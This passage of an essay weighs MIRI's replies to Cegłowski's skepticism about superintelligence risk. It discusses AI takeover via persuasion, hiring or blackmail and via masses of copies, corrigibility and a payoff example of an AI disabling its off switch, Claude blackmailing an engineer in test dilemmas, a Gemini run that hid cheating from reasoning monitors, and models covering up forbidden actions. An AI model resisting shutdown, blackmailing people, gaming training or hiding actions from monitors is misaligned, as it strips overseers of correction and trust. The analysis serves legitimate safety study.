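MIRI replies to the argument from Hawking's cat by saying that an internet connection is enough in a modern economy. Software can trade stocks, open an email account, telephone people, rent computers and hire workers. If an AI had to get its cat into a carrier, it could pay someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to do it. Einstein could train his cat with rewards if he had the time.

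People are also much easier to influence than cats. We act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so an AI could persuade, hire or blackmail us using only words. This is a good reply to Cegłowski's example, because Hawking couldn't use language on his cat. Cegłowski's picture of a machine that can only sit on a server and talk is also out of date, since AI agents already carry out long programming jobs.

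The reply shows that an AI could get some people to do some things, but not that it could get enough people to do everything it needed. People talk to each other, get suspicious and call the police. An AI that needed thousands of workers to build something dangerous would have to deceive most of them for a long time, or give each of them a job that looked harmless by itself.

MIRI also points to human wars, in which even small technological differences have given one group a decisive advantage over another. These wars are better evidence than the emus because people are on both sides, but the winners had better technology and weren't necessarily more intelligent. The wars support the fear of superintelligence only if greater intelligence would quickly produce better technology.

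### The mosquito that fathers only sons

MIRI raises an objection that might seem to support Cegłowski, which is that mosquitoes have survived people's very long effort to get rid of them. It answers that people now know how to drive a mosquito species to extinction. The method is to release males with a gene that makes them father only sons. Those sons inherit the gene and father only sons in turn, until too few females remain.

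A little arithmetic shows how fast this could work. Call c the share of males that carry the gene. A female that mates with a carrier has only carrier sons, while any other female has half sons and half daughters. The share of carriers among males in the next generation is then

c′ = c / (c + (1 − c)/2) = 2c / (1 + c)

The ratio of carriers to ordinary males therefore doubles every generation. If carriers start as 1% of males, they make up about 91% after ten generations. If each female also leaves two surviving offspring on average, the number of females has by then fallen to less than 1% of what it was. A real mosquito population would last longer, because larvae survive better when fewer compete for food, and because mutations might block the gene.

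A gene drive is a gene that spreads by reaching more than the usual half of an animal's offspring. In 2018, Kyrou and colleagues at Imperial College London showed that one could work in the main African malaria mosquito. Their version made females sterile, rather than making all offspring male, and wiped out caged populations within 7 to 11 generations.

By the end of 2025, however, nobody had released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild. That August, Target Malaria, a research consortium, released modified mosquitoes without a gene drive in Burkina Faso, as a step toward later releases with one. The government ordered the project to stop the same month. In Tanzania, scientists had bred mosquitoes that suppress malaria parasites taken from local patients, but kept them in a secure laboratory. A gene drive can spread across borders and may be impossible to recall, so one country's decision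 affects its neighbors. Regulators also want to know what else might happen if a species disappears.

A skeptic can fairly say that a weapon that works on caged mosquitoes is still far from defeating them in the wild. But mosquitoes owe much of their safety to people's caution and disagreements, which they don't cause and which may not last. Their speed and huge numbers of eggs are not the main things protecting them. A hostile AI might have no such scruples about us, though it might still be cautious for its own sake, for instance if it needed people to make its chips.

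### What intelligence can't replace

The best case for Cegłowski's conclusion, which doesn't depend on the emu example, is that extra intelligence brings smaller and smaller gains when information, materials or time are scarce. Meredith's problem in 1932 wasn't a lack of intelligence. A genius in his place, with the same two guns and three men, would probably have killed more birds, but not 20,000 of them.

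Scarce information limits forecasting, for example. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a useful forecast by only about ten days. A superintelligence could make better use of the data than we do, but it couldn't deduce measurements that nobody has taken. MIRI accepts that such limits exist, and notes that all the computing power in the universe couldn't crack a strong encryption key by brute force. It doesn't think these limits matter much, because human ingenuity never came from brute-force calculation.

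Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, argued in *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022) that people became powerful by sharing knowledge and tools across huge groups, rather than through individual brilliance, so a machine that outdoes any one person hasn't yet outdone humanity. She added that we don't know that an advantage in intelligence beats every advantage in other resources. She also noted that people are already close to the best possible performance in some tasks, which leaves little room for a smarter player; even a superintelligence couldn't beat a careful child at tic-tac-toe. The journalist Timothy Lee also questioned how much power intelligence alone would bring, in his 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI.

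In another argument, which he names after the castaways of the television comedy *Gilligan's Island*, Cegłowski similarly says that a lone genius can't do much. MIRI replies that an AI wouldn't be a lone genius, because a server farm could run a separate Einstein on each computer and immediately share whatever one learned with all the others.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, took this further in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) by arguing that the danger doesn't require superintelligence. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. If those copies tried to overpower us, we would be facing something like a hostile nation with a population at least as large as that of the United States.

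This is a strong answer to Grace's point about groups, because the copies would be a group. It is weaker against scarcity of materials and time, since several hundred million extra minds would not speed up physical processes such as concrete setting. Copies of one system may also all make the same mistake. They would start out on computers that people own, power and can switch off. To win, they would need people to miss what they were doing, or fail to agree on a response, until they had enough workers or robots to keep their own machines running. If the necessary factories and experiments took years, people would have far more chances to stop them than in a takeover that lasted a weekend.

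## Slavic pessimism: can people who build bad software build a safe mind?

If people can't count on stopping a hostile superintelligence, they had better build one that isn't hostile. Cegłowski doubts that they could, and he calls this doubt Slavic pessimism, a joke about his own Polish background. "We can't build anything right," he writes on Idle Words. "We can't even build a secure webcam." Laid out in steps, the argument is:

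1. People can't make even simple systems secure.
2. A safe superintelligence would be the most complex system ever built, and its moral fixed point would have to survive thousands of rounds of self-modification.
3. The people who fear superintelligence say that we get only one chance.
4. So we will get it wrong.

Cegłowski takes the third premise from his opponents. They expect a superintelligence with bad values to treat any attempt to correct it as an obstacle, so people would have no chance to recover from their first serious mistake.

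The thousands of rewrites make the task look nearly hopeless. Suppose each rewrite has a chance e of damaging the AI's values, and nobody ever repairs the damage. Then

P(values intact after n rewrites) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each rewrite has a one in a thousand chance of damaging the AI's values (an invented figure), the values have a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000. This is probably too pessimistic, because an AI that started with good values would want to keep them and would check each rewrite for damage. But an AI that started with bad values would protect them just as carefully, so much depends on the first version, which people have to build.

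Mathematical logic also limits how far such an AI could check its successors. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff imagined an AI that acts only when it can prove the action is good, and that builds a successor with the same rule. To approve the successor, it has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that no consistent proof system can prove this about itself, so in the simplest design each generation has to use a weaker system than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial solutions, and the problem affects only an AI that requires proof before it acts. But it supports Cegłowski's suspicion that stable values are hard to guarantee even in theory.

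### Webcams, old bugs and a robbed fund

The webcam was a topical example. Eight days before the talk, attackers had knocked Twitter, Netflix and many other sites offline for people across the United States and Europe by flooding a company called Dyn with traffic. Dyn helped browsers find websites. The traffic came from devices infected with Mirai, a malicious program that searched the internet for cameras, video recorders and routers and tried about 60 common factory usernames and passwords on each.

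This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the makers of those cameras could easily have done better. Giving each camera its own password would have kept Mirai out, and Britain banned shared default passwords in 2024. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Congress in November 2016 that neither the buyers nor the sellers cared, because the attacks hurt somebody else. So the cameras show that people often don't bother to build things securely even when they could.

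Cegłowski is harder to answer when he says that even heavily audited code that has been in use for years can contain crippling errors. In the month of his talk, developers fixed Dirty COW, a nine-year-old flaw that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine running Linux, the operating system on most web servers. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, had tried to fix the underlying problem eleven years earlier, but developers removed his fix because it caused trouble on some machines.

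Cegłowski's remaining example is a theft on Ethereum, a shared digital ledger that can also run programs. One of these programs was The DAO, an investment fund with no managers. It had collected about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. Members could withdraw their share, but the program carried out the steps in the wrong order. In a simplified version, the fund holds 100 coins and 10 of them belong to the attacker:

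1. The fund looks up the attacker's balance, which is 10.
2. It sends the attacker 10 coins.
3. It sets the attacker's balance to 0.

On Ethereum, a program can receive money, and receiving it makes the program run. The attacker's program responded to each payment by requesting another withdrawal. The fund hadn't yet reached step 3, so the attacker's recorded balance was still 10 and the fund paid again. After five rounds, the attacker had 50 coins, 40 of which belonged to other people. If the fund had set the balance to 0 before paying, the second request would have withdrawn nothing.

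On 17 June 2016 the attacker took about 3.6 million ether from The DAO. The price of ether fell from about $20 to about $14 as the news spread, so the stolen ether was worth between about $50 million and $72 million, and Cegłowski's "tens of millions" is right. His "immediately" is a slight exaggeration, since the fund had been open for seven weeks. Programmers had publicly described this type of flaw the week before, and one of The DAO's creators had replied that no money was at risk.

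Cegłowski leaves out how the story ended. The DAO's rules kept the attacker from spending the ether for about four weeks, during which most of Ethereum's users agreed to alter the ledger and give the money back. Some refused on principle and carried on with the old ledger. The programmers had made a terrible mistake, but a delay they had built in for other reasons gave users time to undo the damage.

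### Unsafe, or never built?

A listener could conclude from this argument either that we will fail to make a superintelligence safe or that we will fail to make one at all. Only the second conclusion is comforting, and it depends on the further premise that careless builders can't build powerful things.

Cegłowski's own examples count against that premise. The Mirai botnet was dangerous because hundreds of thousands of badly made cameras worked and were online. Linux ran much of the web while it contained the Dirty COW vulnerability. The DAO was worth robbing because it had raised so much money.

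This pattern exists because builders soon find out when a product doesn't work, but may not find out that it is unsafe until somebody gets hurt. Customers return a camera that shows no picture but keep one that has a bad password, because it seems fine.

Some big software projects do fail outright. In 2005 the FBI abandoned a case-management system after spending about $170 million on it. But the FBI tried again and had a working replacement by 2012. Builders who fail to make something powerful can usually try again, so incompetence tends to delay powerful technology rather than prevent it. But if the third premise is right, builders who make a superintelligence that is powerful but not safe can't try again.

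That leaves the conclusion that we will fail to make a superintelligence safe, which the people who fear superintelligence already believe. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to securing a computer, launching a space probe that nobody can repair, and running a nuclear reactor. Computer systems fail in odd cases that their builders never imagined, and attackers look for those cases. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would likewise find the cases in which its makers' restrictions don't hold, and they conclude that nobody should build one. Cegłowski has much the same view of programmers but takes it as a reason not to worry.

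However, the comparison with security is imperfect, because people attack webcams, while an AI with good values would have no motive to defeat its own safeguards. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a reason to expect loopholes even when nobody is hostile. One reason is that training strengthens whatever earns a high score. If a model can score well by cheating, training may teach it to cheat, even though neither the model nor its makers set out to find a loophole.

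### Planning for mistakes

MIRI accepts much of Slavic pessimism but treats it as advice on how to design AI. It responds to the plan of solving ethics and coding a perfect set of values by saying, "This is a good reason not to try to do that." It argues that a sensible plan avoids having to get everything right on the first try. Developers would give the AI limited tasks instead of open-ended goals, because modest goals are easier to get right and do less harm if they turn out wrong. They would also design the AI to have few side effects and make it corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off.

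Suppose a check catches 99 out of every 100 damaged rewrites, and people repair them. The chance of lasting damage falls from one in a thousand per rewrite to one in a hundred thousand, and the AI's values have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites instead of 37%. Imperfect builders can get very good results if they can see their mistakes and undo them. But the check helps much less if an AI would hide the damage that matters most.

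Corrigibility turned out to be hard to specify too. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues, examined the problem but offered no complete solution. An AI might get 10 points for finishing its task and none if people switch it off first. If it expects a 20% chance of being switched off, it can expect 8 points by leaving the off switch alone and 10 by disabling it. If its makers offer 12 points for being switched off, it will try to get people to press the switch. The makers can make the two outcomes equally attractive, but then the AI has no reason to keep the switch working or to put one in the next AI it builds.

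In its 2017 reply to Cegłowski, MIRI conceded that companies may not choose limited systems if safety costs them profit or lets a competitor get ahead. Sellers of insecure webcams faced a similar temptation, and AI companies now compete to sell agents that can take on longer and more varied jobs. MIRI has since adopted a version of Slavic pessimism. By January 2024, it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it turned to urging governments to halt the race.

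### Values learned from examples

Cegłowski says of the values people hoped to give a superintelligence, "Now go write the code." Nobody had to write those values as code, because developers train a language model on a huge amount of human writing, which teaches it a good deal about what people mean by words like "help" and "harm", and then train it further to behave well. In the Hacker News thread of June 2026, the commenter dan-robertson says today's models are fairly good at grasping what people mean and often bad at carrying it out, roughly the reverse of the literal-minded genie in the talk. Another commenter, zarzavat, thinks AI has been easier to align than people feared. ToValueFunfetti calls that premature, since models still flatter users, lie about their progress and get around restrictions.

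The most detailed evidence on such training comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes attempts to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one of them, the model learns that an engineer who is about to wipe it is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well lowered the average rate of misbehavior across three such tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning well about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of these examples it fell to about 1%.

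The researchers got better results with a less direct method, training the model on conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. This did as well on the three tests with one twenty-eighth as much text, and it also improved behavior on a much broader automated check. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

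Kutasov and colleagues point out that training a model on situations like those in a test can improve its results without removing much of the underlying misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that had the broader training.

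A training mistake at Google also made a model's cheating harder to detect from its reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means cheating to get a high score without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Words associated with cheating became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from about 11.2% at the start to about 36.4% by the end.

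If those signs are a fair measure of the cheating, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. This was a small run that didn't produce any released model, and in a similar run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant. Still, the case closely fits Cegłowski's argument, because skilled engineers made a simple mistake that hid other mistakes from view.

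Models are also becoming harder to monitor even without such an accident. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Claude and other AI models have already attacked real computer systems without permission and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic's interpretability team is now working on ways to inspect a model's internals instead of relying on what it writes.

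The evidence is more encouraging for problems that researchers can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude designed training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. Its best methods reduced all ten, and the gains carried over to a test that wasn't used in training and to larger models. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. So Cegłowski's objection that "we can't build anything right" may matter less if AI does more of the building. But Claude could measure its progress with public tests, which don't exist for failures nobody has thought of yet.

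Overall, trained values have worked better than the talk suggests they would. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. It is reasonable to hold both views. Developers have been able to find failures in one model and do better with the next because no model has yet been powerful enough for a failure to be catastrophic. They are getting the repeated chances that MIRI's plan requires. It isn't clear that what they learn will still work on a system that could prevent them from trying again.

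### When "correct" has an exact meaning

Ordinary software still provides plenty of evidence for pessimism. In December 2021, five years after the talk, the public learned of a critical flaw that had been in Log4j since 2013. Many companies used this free code to record what their software was doing, and an attacker could take over a server just by getting it to record a particular line of text.

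But AI can help find such flaws before attackers do. In October 2024 Big Sleep, an AI agent from Google, found a dangerous flaw in SQLite, a database program that runs inside most phones and web browsers. Google's researchers reported it, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it had reached an official release. Attackers can use the same tools, so defenders won't always get there first. Still, this was a good example of error tolerance, because the builders made a serious mistake and other people noticed in time for them to fix it. Fixing a superintelligent AI could be harder because, unlike SQLite, it might resist.

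Some software has far fewer errors because its builders proved that it was correct. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. Its creators defined exactly what a correct translation is, and a computer checked their proof that CompCert produces one. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested a range of compilers with random programs and found more than 325 bugs. They spent about six years of processor time on CompCert and found no mistranslation in the parts that the proof covered.

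A checked proof even lets people trust work they can't follow. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no way of packing equal balls is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof relied on so much computer calculation that the referees, after years of work, said they were only 99% certain of it. Hales and his colleagues then rewrote it so that a computer could check every step, and they finished in 2014. After that, people could trust the proof without following all of it, as long as they trusted the checking program and made sure that the statement it had checked was really the Kepler conjecture. This also tempers Cegłowski's claim that the attempt to put mathematics on a strict logical foundation ended in disaster. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no such system could settle every question or prove its own consistency,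 but formal proof has still become very useful.

People can build some things correctly when they can say exactly what "correct" means, so Cegłowski's claim that "we can't build anything right" is false as a general rule. For example, the DAO's programmers could have stated that no member may ever withdraw more than their share, and had a computer check the program against that rule.

Nobody knows how to write such a statement for good values. One of Cegłowski's own examples is "don't kill anybody", but it's unclear whether a doctor who switches off a ventilator at the patient's request has broken that rule. If the rule forbids any action that leads to a death, an AI couldn't help build a road, because some people will die in crashes on it. If it forbids only intended deaths, it permits a paper clip maximizer that kills people as a side effect of collecting iron. People handle such cases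 by judgment, and they often disagree. Each exception they write down raises new cases, and a powerful AI would eventually meet cases that nobody had considered.

A proof also covers only what is in its statement. A program can track a bank balance exactly, but it has to recognize "harm" in the outside world from imperfect evidence. Researchers have proved properties of small neural networks when they could express those properties in numbers. In 2017, for instance, Guy Katz and colleagues checked networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system against rules about distances, angles and speeds. No one can yet state "has good values" as a property of a network's weights, so no one can prove that a network has them.

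Training avoids this difficulty by teaching values through examples, but without the guarantee that a proof would provide. Developers can still use proofs on the ordinary software around an AI, such as the program that controls which files it may open. That would remove many of the careless errors Cegłowski complains about, but it wouldn't stop the AI from persuading someone to give it the files.
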